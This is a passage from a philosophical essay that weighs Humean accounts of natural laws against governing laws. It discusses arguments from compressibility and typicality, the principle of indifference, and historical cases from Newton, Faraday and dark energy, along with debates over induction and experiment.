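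To support premise 3, Filomeno imagines a world that lasts for *N* instants and is in one of two states, 0 or 1, at each. Its history is a string of *N* digits, and there are 2ᴺ possible histories. A world with more places and properties would need a longer string, but we could still write its history in digits as long as everything in it is finite.

A history is regular to the extent that we can describe it in fewer digits than it contains, much as a computer compresses a file. If *N* is 30, there are about 1.07 billion histories. A description that saves more than 20 digits has at most nine digits. There are 1,023 such descriptions, counting the empty one, two with one digit, four with two, and so on up to 512 with nine. Each describes at most one history, so we can compress fewer than one history in a million by more than 20 digits.

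The same holds for any larger *N*. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻²⁰ descriptions are shorter than *N* − 20 digits, so the share of histories that we can compress this much is less than

2ᴺ⁻²⁰/2ᴺ = 1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

Saving 20 digits is a very low standard for a long history. Fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of the histories that are a thousand digits long can be described in half as many digits.

This count does not depend on which language we use for the descriptions, provided that we choose it in advance. Someone could invent a language in which a single 0 stands for a very messy history, rather like Lewis's predicate F. But nearly all the other messy histories would still lack short descriptions, because the language would have too few of them.

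Premise 3 is therefore secure, but premise 8 is false as it stands. If all histories of a thousand digits are equally probable, each has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, including the messiest, so something overwhelmingly unlikely was bound to happen. Filomeno answers that the regularity of our world extends through nearly the whole sequence, unlike an odd pattern that turns up somewhere in a long random one. He adds that unlikely things are to be expected when there are many opportunities for them, as when a monkey types for long enough, but a single universe has only one.

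These answers do not explain why a regular history should need more explanation than an equally improbable messy one. A thousand heads in a row make us suspicious because a two-headed coin would produce them. A particular jumble of heads and tails is just as improbable with a fair coin, but no likely kind of cheating would produce it. So an improbable event needs explaining when a plausible alternative would make it much more probable. Premise 8 therefore depends on a comparison between Humeanism and its rivals, which the count alone does not provide.

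### Equal shares for all histories

The principle of indifference in premise 4 has been in dispute for centuries. Each card in a pack has a probability of 1/52 of being on top if somebody has shuffled the pack well. No such process made the possible histories of the universe equally probable, and it seems suspicious that we could learn how probable they are from knowing nothing about them.

Filomeno replies that the probabilities in his argument are degrees of confidence, and do not describe any process that selected our world. He borrows a defence of equal confidence from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Suppose you must divide your confidence between two possibilities and have no evidence about either. We can measure your inaccuracy by taking the difference between your confidence in each possibility and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then adding the squares of these differences.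 If you divide your confidence equally, your inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whichever possibility is true. If you put 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, your inaccuracy is 0.02 if the one you favoured is true, but 1.62 if it is false. Dividing your confidence equally therefore keeps your greatest possible inaccuracy as low as it can be.

A still more cautious response would be to have no degree of confidence at all. The philosopher John Norton recommends this in cases of complete ignorance, and Filomeno accepts that it is often the better policy, because a coin might be biased, for example, or we might have left a possibility off our list. But he thinks neither danger arises here. Humeans hold that no chance process produced the mosaic, so there was none that could have been biased. They also say which histories are possible, since they follow Lewis in holding that any rearrangement of the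 world's contents is a possible world.

Humeans draw the opposite conclusion from the same absence of chances. *The Necessity of Accidents*, by Dorst and Lange, summarises their reply that no objective probability distribution makes the existence of laws unlikely, so critics who call it a fluke are begging the question. I think this reply has some force because, without a chance process, equal confidence can't match any real chances, even though it also can't go wrong by ignoring a bias.

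Filomeno also needs to assume that degrees of confidence can be added together, because equal confidence in each history does not by itself mean more confidence in a large group of histories than in a small one. On Norton's approach, someone completely ignorant can take the same attitude to *A*, to *B* and to "*A* or *B*". Filomeno answers that once we know all the possibilities and are equally confident in each, we have no good reason not to add. He also mentions the standard argument that people whose degrees of confidence don't add in this way will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose them money.

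Another difficulty is that equal confidence depends on how we divide up the cases. In an example by Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less is 1/2. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8, because such a cube has a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre.

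Filomeno says that this cannot happen in his finite model, because the Humean list of possible histories is fixed and nobody may add to it or split its members. But we can fix the list without giving each history the same probability. With two instants, the histories are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and we could give each a probability of a quarter. We could instead give a third to each possible number of 1s (zero, one or two). Then 00 and 11 would get a third each, and 01 and 10 would get a sixth each.

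With a thousand instants, the choice of division makes an enormous difference. The history of all 0s has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ on the first division and 1/1,001 on the second. Any history with at most 400 1s, or at least 600, has a description that saves more than 20 digits, because strings with such unequal numbers of 0s and 1s are comparatively rare. Together, these histories have a probability of about 80 per cent on the second division. Premise 7 would then be false by the standard of regularity used in the count. However, a history that merely contains more 0s than 1s is still far less orderly than ours.

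*Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* suggests choosing between divisions by considering which facts come first in the order of explanation. This would probably favour Filomeno, because in a Humean world particular events are more basic than totals. But the proposal is only a partial solution, and a Humean could decline to apply it to whole worlds.

Infinitely many histories would also pose a problem. They cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite instead of 1. Filomeno avoids the problem by keeping his model finite, and doubts that this restriction leaves out anything important. Another argument against Humeanism starts from the infinite case and uses no probabilities.

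### Lazarovici's theorem

Lazarovici (2020) relies on typicality in *Typical Humean worlds have no laws*. A property is typical in a set if nearly all the members have it, and atypical if nearly none do. For example, nearly all lottery tickets lose and nearly all real numbers are irrational, so these properties are typical. We can often tell what is typical without choosing an exact measure. The Sahara, for instance, is nearly all sand whether we go by area, volume or weight.

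Physicists already use typicality to test theories. Under Newton's laws, particles fired at two slits could always land in the striped pattern known from quantum mechanics if their starting positions and speeds were extremely special. But nobody defends Newtonian mechanics this way, because almost any observation would then be compatible with it. According to Lazarovici, if a theory makes an important feature of the world atypical, we should look for a further explanation of it or, as a last resort, give up the theory.

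Lazarovici thinks philosophical theories about what exists should meet the same standard. Leibniz, for instance, held that minds and bodies do not affect each other and that God had synchronised them in advance. Without God, Leibniz could still have said that your arm just happens to go up whenever you decide to raise it. This would have been absurd, since there are vastly more ways for minds and bodies to be out of step than in step. Lazarovici thinks Humeans make a similar claim about events in general.

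In his simplest model, a world is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a law is a computer program that prints the whole sequence. For example, the sequence 010101… has a program that prints "01" forever. The program can be any finite length.

We can list all possible programs from shortest to longest, with programs of the same length in alphabetical order. Each program prints at most one sequence, so we can also list all the sequences that have programs. But no list contains every sequence. Given any list, we can construct a sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second sequence, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place.

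There are countably many programs but uncountably many sequences, so the sequences with programs are a vanishingly small part of the whole, as fractions are among the real numbers. Nearly all worlds in this model therefore have no laws. Lazarovici allows only languages that finite rules can translate into some language people know, in order to exclude predicates like Lewis's F.

Real laws do not determine the history of the world on their own. Newton's laws, for instance, determine how particles will move only given their masses, positions and speeds, as well as the gravitational constant. Lazarovici therefore takes as given everything that happens in some large region *V*, such as the whole history of the universe up to today, which must include enough to fix the constants of nature. Each deterministic law then allows only one future. Since there are countably many laws and uncountably many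 futures, nearly every future breaks every deterministic law.

This result concerns the rest of a history, given one part of it. To extend it to whole worlds, Lazarovici needs a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of worlds as length does to sets of points on a line. He assumes that, whatever happens in *V*, each single arrangement of some distant region *U* has size zero. A countable set of such arrangements then has size zero too. If μ is the measure and we average over everything that could happen in *V*, we get

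μ(lawful worlds) ≤ ∫ μ(lawful arrangements of *U* | *V*) dμ(*V*) = 0.

The theorem does not apply to a finite world, because a long enough program can list everything that happens in it. Lazarovici says that Humeans could avoid the theorem by insisting that the world is finite, with no continuous quantities, or that laws have to cover only a finite number of observations. He considers the first an unjustified restriction on physics and the second a form of instrumentalism. Insisting on a finite world would not help much, because only a small fraction of the histories with *N* digits are highly regular.

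The theorem is harder to apply to laws that involve chance. A law that gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1 is logically compatible with every sequence, so typical worlds could obey it. Lazarovici answers that such a law describes only noise. An informative chance law has to make some events very likely given others. For example, the history of the solar system makes it very likely that the earth will still be in orbit ten seconds from now. He argues that such connections are atypical too, because Humeans put no limits on how one part of the world can be combined with another. He admits that this part of the argument is less rigorous and needs a measure on which different parts of the world are strongly independent.

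### Worlds that are only partly regular

Suppose a world is represented by a sequence with 0 in every even place and the results of coin tosses in the odd places, perhaps beginning 1000100010100000. Anyone living in this world would soon discover the law that every second digit is 0. But there is almost certainly no finite program that prints the whole sequence, because it would have to print the coin tosses too. Under Lazarovici's theorem, this world therefore counts as one without laws.

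There are uncountably many sequences like this, one for every way of filling in the odd places. The set of them has the same cardinality as the set of all sequences. So we cannot show that partly regular worlds are rare just by comparing an uncountable set with a countable one.

Suppose we use a measure that treats every digit as an independent toss of a fair coin. The probability that the first *k* even places all contain 0 is then 1/2ᵏ. This approaches zero as *k* grows, so the set of partly regular sequences, those with 0 in every even place, has size zero. Now suppose we use a measure on which the odd digits are still independent fair tosses but the even digits are always 0. Each single sequence still has size zero, but the set of partly regular sequences has size one. Lazarovici therefore needs an assumption beyond single worlds having size zero to exclude the second measure.

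This gap matters because Foster's example is one of partial order. The law of gravitation does not by itself determine everything that bodies do, since they also have electric charges and collide with one another. If some quantum events are matters of chance, then even all the laws of physics together leave part of history open. (In Bohmian mechanics, the theory Esfeld favours, the laws are deterministic.)

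The finite count covers partial order better. A history with 0 in every even place can be described with about half as many digits, so it easily meets the requirement of saving 20 digits. But Filomeno has to assume that all histories are equally probable, whereas Lazarovici's theorem about deterministic laws needs a much weaker assumption. Neither has shown that partial order is rare on every reasonable measure.

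Esfeld's ontology contains a simple kind of partial order. In Lazarovici's example of five particles, Esfeld's rules allow the last distance to take any value in a range, while three-dimensional space allows at most two values. Two points have zero length by the ordinary measure. So if space is only a summary of the distances, it is atypical for five particles to fit into three dimensions, even before we consider their motion. The constraint Esfeld added in 2025 doesn't change this, because it excludes only exact matches.

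### Unexplained does not mean random

In the comparison with the screen, the film would be so surprising because something generates the noise and we know what random pixels usually look like. According to Humeans, nothing generates the mosaic. It is unexplained, but nobody drew it at random from a collection of mostly messy mosaics.

Loewer (2021), in *Are Humean Laws Flukes?*, argues that Strawson and Foster are wrong to infer that a generalisation would be a fluke without a governing law. Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, reports two more of Loewer's replies, one of which is that we have no theory for choosing a measure over possible mosaics. When physicists say that nearly all states of a gas have some property, they rely on a measure that goes naturally with the laws of motion, but there are no such laws over and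 above the mosaics to supply a measure for them.

The other reply is that Humeans are committed only to metaphysical independence, not to probabilistic independence. A street can be wet or dry, and the people in it can have their umbrellas up or down. All four combinations are possible, but wet streets and open umbrellas tend to go together. In the same way, Humeans can say that any future could follow our past without saying that every future is equally probable. Lazarovici thinks that anyone who expects strong correlations between different parts of the mosaic has in effect given up Humeanism, but if Loewer is right, this does not follow. Still, rain connects wet streets with open umbrellas, and Humeans have nothing comparable to connect one part of the mosaic with another.

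Lazarovici would say he doesn't need a theory to choose the measure, because all reasonable measures agree, as they do about the Sahara. But some measures disagree. We could number the programs that print infinite sequences and give a weight of 1/2 to the sequence printed by the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, adding the weights where two programs print the same sequence. The weights add up to 1, so lawful worlds get all the weight. He would reject this measure because it is biased in favour of order. However, scientists have a similar bias when they prefer simple theories to complicated ones that fit the same observations, and few people think them unreasonable.

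A worse reply is that we already know the world is regular, so its regularity should not surprise us. Filomeno finds this reply in Beebee's paper and objects that it misses the point. After seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row, we can be certain that it did, but we can still ask how likely this was if the coin was fair.

Loewer also offers a revised version of Lewis's account, the Package Deal Account, on which it is no accident that our universe has a best system. On this account, we judge the laws and the basic properties of the world together, as one package. Esfeld could not easily adopt it, because he decides what the basic facts are before comparing systems.

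### Chaotic laws

Humeans can also reply that an orderly governing law would be as much of a coincidence as an orderly history without one. In Linford's account, Loewer points out that if governing laws are possible, then so are governing laws that produce chaos. For every messy history without governing laws, there could be a law that requires exactly that history. In the finite model, there would be 2ᴺ such laws, and fewer than one in a million of them would require a history that we could compress by more than 20 digits.

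Filomeno answers that the problem arises only for Humeans, because only they say that the whole history of the world is a brute fact. Other philosophers can explain the state of the world at one time by an earlier state and the laws. But this explanation takes the laws for granted, so we can still ask how surprising it is that they are orderly, and saying that the laws may have a further explanation doesn't provide one.

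Lazarovici, in a more detailed answer, first doubts that chaotic laws are as common as chaotic histories. If we change Newton's law of gravitation slightly, for instance by altering the constant, we get another simple law. But if we change an orderly history slightly in one small region, it will usually no longer obey any simple law. This shows that laws similar to a simple law are often simple too, but not that most possible laws are simple.

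His main answer is that the comparison should hold fixed what each theory says exists. Humeans say the world contains particles, and nearly all possible arrangements of the particles are messy. Their opponents say it also contains certain laws, the ones physicists are trying to discover. On their theory, we should consider only worlds with those laws, and all such worlds are orderly. In the same way, if everything moves in only three dimensions, we infer that space has three dimensions. Why space does not have more is a separate question.

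I think this partly assumes the order it was meant to explain. Physicists look for simple laws because the world appears orderly. If we put those laws into the hypothesis, it is hardly surprising that the world it describes is orderly. Lazarovici himself rejects explanations that assume initial conditions from which *P* follows and then derive *P*. Someone could say that assuming orderly laws to derive an orderly world is not much better.

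Holding a particular law fixed is better in one respect, because scientists do test particular laws. Newton did not have to defend all the absurd laws of gravitation he might have proposed. But a particular law also needs to be plausible before we look at the evidence. If there are 2ᴺ possible laws and we have no reason to favour any of them, the right one is extremely improbable at the start, so holding it fixed moves the improbability from the prediction to the hypothesis.

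### A ratio of likelihoods

We can see where the improbability goes by writing the comparison out. Let *O* be the statement that the history of the world is orderly, *G* the hypothesis that some law governs it, and *H* the hypothesis that nothing does. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*G* | *O*)/P(*H* | *O*) = [P(*O* | *G*)/P(*O* | *H*)] × [P(*G*)/P(*H*)].

The left-hand side compares how probable the two hypotheses are once we know that the world is orderly. The first ratio on the right, called the ratio of likelihoods, compares how strongly they lead us to expect order. The last ratio compares how probable they were beforehand.

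If *H* is true and every history is equally probable, then P(*O* | *H*) is less than 1/1,048,576, where "orderly" means that we can compress the history by more than 20 digits. To find P(*O* | *G*), we have to consider every law *L* that might govern the world:

P(*O* | *G*) = Σ P(*L* | *G*) × P(*O* | *L*).

If each law requires a single history, P(*O* | *L*) is 1 for laws that require an orderly history and 0 for the others. So P(*O* | *G*) is the share of our confidence that we gave to orderly laws in advance. If we gave all 2ᴺ laws equal shares, P(*O* | *G*) equals P(*O* | *H*), so the order of the world is no evidence for governing laws.

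But if we gave orderly laws a share of only one per cent, the ratio would be more than 10,000 to 1. Even somebody who had thought Humeanism a thousand times more probable than governing laws, perhaps because it needs fewer kinds of thing, should now think governing laws at least ten times more probable. Stricter standards of order could make the advantage far larger, and no ordinary preference for fewer kinds of thing would outweigh it.

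A Humean can ask for the same treatment. If she may give one per cent of her confidence to orderly histories, the ratio goes back to 1. Cronin argues in *Regularity theories disconfirmed* that the comparison favours governing laws, because regularity theories are worse at unifying what we observe. Any such argument needs a reason to expect order from laws more than from histories.

Believers in governing laws have a reason, independent of the coincidence argument, to favour simple laws. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) explains that if laws are objective and do not follow from our observations, we need something like simplicity to rule out a vast range of needlessly complicated laws that fit the same observations. But this shows only that they need to favour simple laws, not that the actual laws have to be simple. Humeans also prefer simple theories, and can translate "A simple law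 governs the world" into "The history of the world has a simple summary."

Expecting a simple law may still be different, because it takes only one assumption about one thing, while a Humean who expects a simple history has to expect countless separate events to fit together although nothing connects them. I think this difference is what makes the coincidence argument persuasive. But it is a judgement about which hypotheses are plausible in advance, and neither Filomeno's count nor Lazarovici's theorem proves it.

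The ratio also depends on the kind of governing law. If a basic law can have any content, which is a premise of the objection in *Can Primitive Laws Explain?*, there is little reason to expect an orderly one. Armstrong's relations between universals give us more reason to expect order, because they cover whole kinds of particle at once. But this requires many particles to belong to the same few kinds, which is already a form of order. A god who wanted creatures to be able to make plans would also make order likely, but we would then have to consider the prior probability that such a god exists.

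Anyone who expects governing laws to be simple should also say what would count against the existence of such laws, and Lazarovici does. He writes that his belief in them depends on the success of science, and that if gravity stopped working tomorrow, he would admit that Humeans had probably been right.

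## Whether scientific practice can accept unexplained regularities

Lazarovici bases his belief in governing laws on the success of science, but scientists have often succeeded by relying on regularities they could not explain. The most famous example is Newton's law of gravity, which covered planets, comets and tides, although Newton could not say why bodies attract one another.

### Newton and Leibniz on gravity

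In the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not discovered the cause of gravity and wrote that he would "frame no hypotheses" about it. He did say that the cause must reach the centres of the sun and planets without losing strength, and that it must act on all the matter in a body. Pushing by contact, the usual kind of mechanical cause, acts only on surfaces.

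Leibniz thought that some matter must push the planets towards the sun. In a letter that a weekly paper printed in May 1712, he complained that people who explained attraction by a law God had made were appealing to a perpetual miracle. He did not mind calling gravity an occult quality if this meant a mechanism nobody had found yet. But he called attraction without any mechanism an "unreasonable occult quality" that not even God could make clear.

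In a draft answer transcribed by The Newton Project, Newton wrote that he and his supporters had shown that gravity exists and had left its cause for others to find, "whether mechanically or otherwise". He argued that inertia also lacked a mechanical explanation, yet nobody called it a miracle. He added that we can understand how the wheels of a clock drive one another without knowing why the weight that powers it is heavy.

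Newton also had evidence against the popular theory that a vortex of fluid carried the planets round the sun. For each planet to speed up near the sun as it does, fluid four times as far from the sun would have to take sixteen times as long to go round, but for the planets' years to obey Kepler's third law, it would have to take only eight times as long. Comets were also a problem, because they cross the solar system in every direction, whereas a vortex would sweep them along with it.

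Neither Leibniz nor Newton thought attraction was a brute fact. Leibniz demanded a mechanism, and Newton regarded the cause as unknown. Kirsten Walsh quotes a passage from Newton's *Opticks* in which he proposes principles of motion and leaves "their Causes to be found out". Newton's example therefore shows that a law can explain tides and orbits before anyone has explained the law, but it does not show that the law has no explanation.

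Leibniz's complaint, like Esfeld's opium argument, is that a basic power of attraction explains nothing. Leibniz concluded that physicists should look for something better, whereas Esfeld concludes that there is nothing better to find. The complaint also applies to governing laws, because Leibniz objected just as strongly to a divine law that produced attraction without any intelligible means.

General relativity provides part of what Leibniz wanted from a theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, when a body moves, its pull on even the most distant objects changes immediately. In Einstein's, matter curves the spacetime around it, changes in that curvature spread at the speed of light, and a planet responds only to the curvature where it is. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away reached Earth within two seconds of each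 other, as expected if both travel at the speed of light. So Newton was right to leave the question open, although the answer did not involve a fluid that pushes planets. But Einstein's equation only describes how curvature depends on matter and energy, so a physicist who wants to know why matter curves spacetime at all is in much the same position as Newton was.

### Neutrinos, fields and dark energy

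Emery argues that physicists are not content to leave regularities unexplained. She says they follow the principle that a well-established pattern must have a reason why it occurs, even if the only way to supply one is to introduce something strange and new. Showing that the pattern is part of a wider one does not satisfy this principle.

Her first example is the neutrino. In the early twentieth century, physicists found that energy seemed to disappear in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity in which a nucleus emits an electron. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested, as a "desperate remedy", that an unseen particle carried the missing energy away. Niels Bohr proposed instead that energy is conserved only on average. In 1933 Charles Ellis and Nevill Mott showed that the energies of the electrons have a sharp upper limit. If energy were conserved only on average, some electrons should have exceeded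 that limit. Physicists soon accepted the neutrino, though nobody detected one directly until 1956.

Another example is the electromagnetic field. Michael Faraday noticed that magnetic forces act along curved lines and that the material between two bodies can affect the forces between them. He inferred that the bodies were not simply acting on each other at a distance, and proposed a field between them without knowing what a field was. It might have consisted of tiny particles or of lines of force that existed by themselves. James Clerk Maxwell later pictured it as a fluid full of whirling tubes.

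Emery's most recent case is dark energy. In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they called whatever is responsible "dark energy", although they knew almost nothing about it. They could have avoided positing anything mysterious by saying that the expansion *always* speeds up. Emery takes their refusal to settle for this as evidence that a wider pattern is not the kind of explanation they wanted.

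Emery then applies the principle to metaphysics. Most philosophers who study laws think their theories should fit the content of our best science. Emery replies that we have no reason to trust that content unless we also trust the methods that produced it, so philosophers should follow the same principle. In a Newtonian world, force equals mass times acceleration in every observed case. Saying that it does so in all cases is no better an explanation than saying that the universe's expansion always speeds up. So the explanation must be that the equation is a law, which means that the law governs.

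Philosophers may not know how a law governs, but astronomers also accepted dark energy without knowing how it works. Emery used to think that governing was a form of grounding. She now leans towards treating it as a separate relation, partly because some laws involve chance. For example, a law can give each of many atoms a very high chance of going up through a magnet. This can be the reason most of them go up, even though the law does not guarantee it. Her new view avoids Coates's objection that full grounds guarantee what they ground, but it requires another basic relation in the world.

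A Humean can reply that in each of these cases physicists explained one regularity by a wider one. Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, gives the example of emus, which cannot fly because a bird of their size and weight would need a different kind of wing. This explanation fits emus into the general patterns of aerodynamics without mentioning any necessary connection. Beebee thinks a necessary connection could be the *only* possible explanation of a regularity just when no deeper regularity covers it.

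Emery's cases mostly fit this description. The neutrino reconciled beta decay with the conservation of energy, and in 1934 Enrico Fermi worked out a detailed theory of it. Physicists eventually gave up Maxwell's whirling tubes but kept his equations. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz said he knew no better answer to the question of what Maxwell's theory was than "Maxwell's system of equations". Emery counts Einstein's cosmological constant as one possible form of dark energy, and this constant is just an extra term in his equation for gravity. If it is the right answer, a revised law explains the acceleration, and a Humean can accept that law.

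In the dark energy example, astronomers' dissatisfaction with a bare regularity is not evidence that laws govern. They wanted to know how the accelerating expansion of the universe fits with the rest of physics. They would not have learned this from being told that the expansion always speeds up, or that a governing law makes it speed up.

Emery could answer that her principle makes no exception for the most fundamental regularity, but physicists apply it by looking for more physics. Smithson, in *Non-Humean Laws and Scientific Practice*, points out that physics textbooks do not usually discuss what explains the regularity described by Schrödinger's equation. The historical cases support the rule that physicists should keep looking for wider laws, and Esfeld can accept that rule. The cases are harder to reconcile with his view of what exists. He can include neutrinos, because they are particles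 that move, but he has to treat the field as a way of describing motion, whereas Faraday and Maxwell thought they were looking for something real.

### Smithson's Oracle

Smithson uses scientific practice to argue for the opposite conclusion. In Smithson's example, scientists consult an all-knowing Oracle whom they have every reason to trust. She tells them that the world obeys Newton's equations throughout its history, but only because God issued a peculiar decree. As long as the universe is in one of the states it actually passes through, particles must obey Newton's equations. If it were ever in any other state, all matter would be annihilated.

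Everything that actually happens is as the scientists believed. A Humean will therefore say that the laws are still Newton's, whereas someone who believes in governing laws should say that the real law is God's decree. Suppose a lawyer asks a physicist testifying about a car crash what would have happened if the driver had braked earlier. Braking earlier would have put the universe in a state it never actually enters, so under the decree all matter would have been annihilated.

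Smithson thinks no physicist would go on giving this answer. Scientists at work hardly ever think about what might lie behind the patterns they study, and people cannot plan or teach without asking ordinary questions about what would happen if things were different. The scientists would also have no practical reason to change, since their predictions and inventions would work as well as before. They would therefore go on treating Newton's equations as the laws. In another story, the Oracle says that nothing governs the world, and Smithson expects scientists to carry on in that case too.

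Someone might object that the scientists would only be pretending, or would have changed what they mean by "law". Smithson compares laws with solid objects. When physicists discovered that tables are not continuously full of matter, people went on calling tables solid, because their use of the word had never depended on a theory about the inside of a table. Similarly, scientists do not identify laws by first deciding what makes something a law.

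This argument is fairly convincing about what scientists would *call* laws. It does not show that the physicist's ordinary answer about the driver would be true, and Smithson does not claim that it does. He also accepts that philosophers could drop the word "law" and still ask whether there are necessary connections in nature. But the argument supports Esfeld's position. If research would go on in the same way whatever lay behind the patterns, it is hard to see how research could discover what lies behind them.

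The story in which nothing governs the world helps him less, because in it the Oracle does not say what will happen next. Scientists might well keep expecting the usual regularities, perhaps because they cannot help it, but they could still wonder whether this was reasonable.

### Reasons to expect more of the same

The probability that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row is 1/1,024. Getting heads on the first nine tosses raises that probability to 1/2 without making the tenth toss any more likely to land heads. Dretske argued in 1977 that evidence confirms a law only if it makes unexamined cases more likely to resemble the examined ones. He thought that a mere general truth could not get such support from its instances, because it does not explain them.

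Armstrong developed this idea into an argument for necessary connections. Suppose every electron observed in a magnetic field has curved. Armstrong thinks we should first infer the best explanation, which is that a law connects having charge with curving. The law then implies that other electrons will curve too. If Armstrong is right that a regularity does not explain its own observed cases, a Humean who equates the law with the regularity has no explanation to infer, and so no reason to expect the next electron to curve. Foster defends induction in much the same way.

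Beebee accepts for the sake of argument that necessary connections explain regularities. But when we make a prediction, we know only about the past regularity. We could explain it by a necessary connection that lasts forever, or by one that has held *so far*. Beebee imagines God gluing two universals together for a few billion years and then removing the glue. Armstrong can hardly rule this out, because he thinks the connections could have been different and allows that different laws might hold in different "cosmic epochs".

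One might reply that a permanent connection is simpler than one that ends on a certain date. Beebee answers that "so far" does not mention a date and leaves open whether the connection will end. An injury to a football team's best striker can be a good explanation of why the team has failed to score, even if it does not tell us when he will be back. Foster finds a law that applies for only part of history more puzzling than a permanent one, because it is hard to see why one moment should be so special. But someone who doubts induction can ask why we should expect laws to last at all. Beebee concludes that believers in necessary connections have no better answer than Humeans do.

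Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, assumes that Beebee is right about this but thinks Humeans have an additional problem. It may be impossible to convince a determined sceptic, but a philosopher's own views should at least not give her reasons for scepticism. Armstrong can consistently believe that a permanent connection is the best explanation, even if the sceptic disagrees. Bhogal argues that Humeans cannot defend themselves this way.

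Bhogal argues that we should expect a pattern to extend only as far as its explanation does, unless we have some special information. For example, if you know that a computer screen will show a film for exactly five minutes and then switch to random dots, and you have watched for two minutes, you should expect three more minutes of film. Similarly, if everyone in a medical sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia, but only because of a bias in how the researchers chose the sample, you should not expect the same pattern in other people.

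Humeans can still make many ordinary predictions. If you have seen twenty black ravens, you can expect the next five to be black, because the wider pattern that all ravens are black would explain all twenty-five. But no wider pattern could explain the widest ones. If the conservation of energy is among them, Humeans should not infer that energy is always conserved from its conservation in every case so far. This is a serious problem for Esfeld, because the patterns affected are the ones he says science cannot explain.

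Bhogal is a Humean and hopes that the widest patterns will turn out to be an exception. His examples leave some room for this, because in each we know something that makes the pattern unlikely to continue: the screen will switch to random dots, or the researchers chose an unusual group of people. We know nothing like this about the universe as a whole, and Humeans do not think that a random process produced it. Perhaps a lack of explanation is usually a bad sign only because we usually have such knowledge. However, this would remove only one reason for doubt, and Humeans would still need a reason to be confident that the patterns will continue.

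Ismael (2023), in *Humean Disillusion*, argues that no amount of observation brings a Humean any closer to knowing the laws, because Humean laws depend on the whole mosaic of particular facts. If the world consisted of ten coin tosses, observing each toss would fill in a tenth of its history. But Humeans put no limit on the size of the mosaic, and any part of it could belong to a larger whole with a completely different overall pattern. Similarly, a few entries from an endless list of positive and negative numbers give no information about the sum of the rest.

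Loewer and the philosopher David Albert suggested to Ismael that this is just the problem of induction, which everyone faces. A Humean can start with more confidence in worlds whose parts resemble the whole. Believers in governing laws have to do something similar, and must also infer a law from the complete pattern. Ismael replies that in most of the worlds Humeans consider possible, the parts don't resemble the whole, and Lazarovici's theorem gives this some support. She could also choose to be confident that her socks match the Queen's underwear, but she still couldn't learn about the underwear by looking at her socks.

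The comparison is a little unfair, because we already know a lot about how people choose their clothes, and none of it suggests such a connection. We have no experience of other universes from which to judge that orderly ones are rare. Beebee's argument also shows that anyone who believes in governing laws has to start with some confidence that those laws are simple and permanent. Still, believers in such laws can say what would keep the world orderly if they are right, which Humeans cannot do.

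### Ørsted's compass

Dewar and Weatherall (2026) argue in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that Humeanism has even more trouble with experiments than with predicting how the next electron will behave. In an experiment, scientists deliberately create circumstances that would not otherwise have arisen.

In April 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted placed a compass needle parallel to a wire and ran a current through the wire. The needle turned until it was at right angles to the wire. Other people had looked for an effect with the needle starting at right angles, and had seen nothing. The magnetic field of a current circles the wire, so their needle may already have been pointing along the field. Historians disagree about whether Ørsted made his discovery by accident, but nobody had tried his arrangement before. Others soon began deliberate experiments of the same kind. André-Marie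 Ampère, for example, found that two parallel wires attract or repel each other depending on the directions of their currents.

Experimenters often work out what would happen in a new situation if a certain law were true, and then create that situation to see whether it does. Dewar and Weatherall think this makes sense only if the law holds whether or not anyone does the experiment. They see no reason why a summary of what happens in the world should also apply to an arrangement that an experimenter is about to create. Creating it might even change which summary is best.

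A thought experiment adapted from Michael Tooley describes a world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Whenever paper meets rock, the rock particle disappears, and whenever scissor meets paper, the paper particle disappears. Rock and scissor have never met. A scientist called Lucy plans to bring them together, but she gives up science first, and nobody else ever does the experiment. We would normally say that Lucy missed the chance to find out what would happen. But if the laws only summarise events, there may be no law about rock and scissor, and so nothing for her to have found out. On Lewis's account of claims about what would have happened, it could be true that one of the two particles would have beaten the other, but neither true that rock would have won nor true that scissor would have won.

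Dewar and Weatherall consider several Humean replies. Humeans could say that real laws are not separate rules for each pair of particles, so what happens with paper might settle what rock and scissor would do. Dewar and Weatherall answer that there then seems to be no point in paying for Lucy's experiment, because the rest of history already fixes the law, and the law is certain to stay true if nobody tests it. Humeans could add that physicists may not yet have worked out which law fits that history best. Dewar and Weatherall reply that physicists would then need a better theory, not a new experiment, and that employing mathematicians would cost less. Humeans could also suggest that rock and scissor might have met in some distant galaxy, but Dewar and Weatherall think a Humean has no reason to expect events there to match events in Lucy's laboratory.

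They also see a problem if Lucy does go ahead. For a Humean, her result helps make the law what it is. Her knowledge would then be like that of a clockmaker, who knows how a clock will run because he designed it, whereas scientists are supposed to be like everyone else, who has to examine the clock to find out.

A Humean has a better reply to the question of funding. The mosaic that the laws summarise is the whole history of the world, including the future, so if Lucy is going to do the experiment, her result is already part of it. Dewar and Weatherall's objection mistakenly treats her experiment as an addition to a history that was complete before she began. A physicist who proposes that rock beats scissor makes a claim about the whole of history, and if scissor wins, the claim is false. So a Humean can explain how an experiment tests a law.

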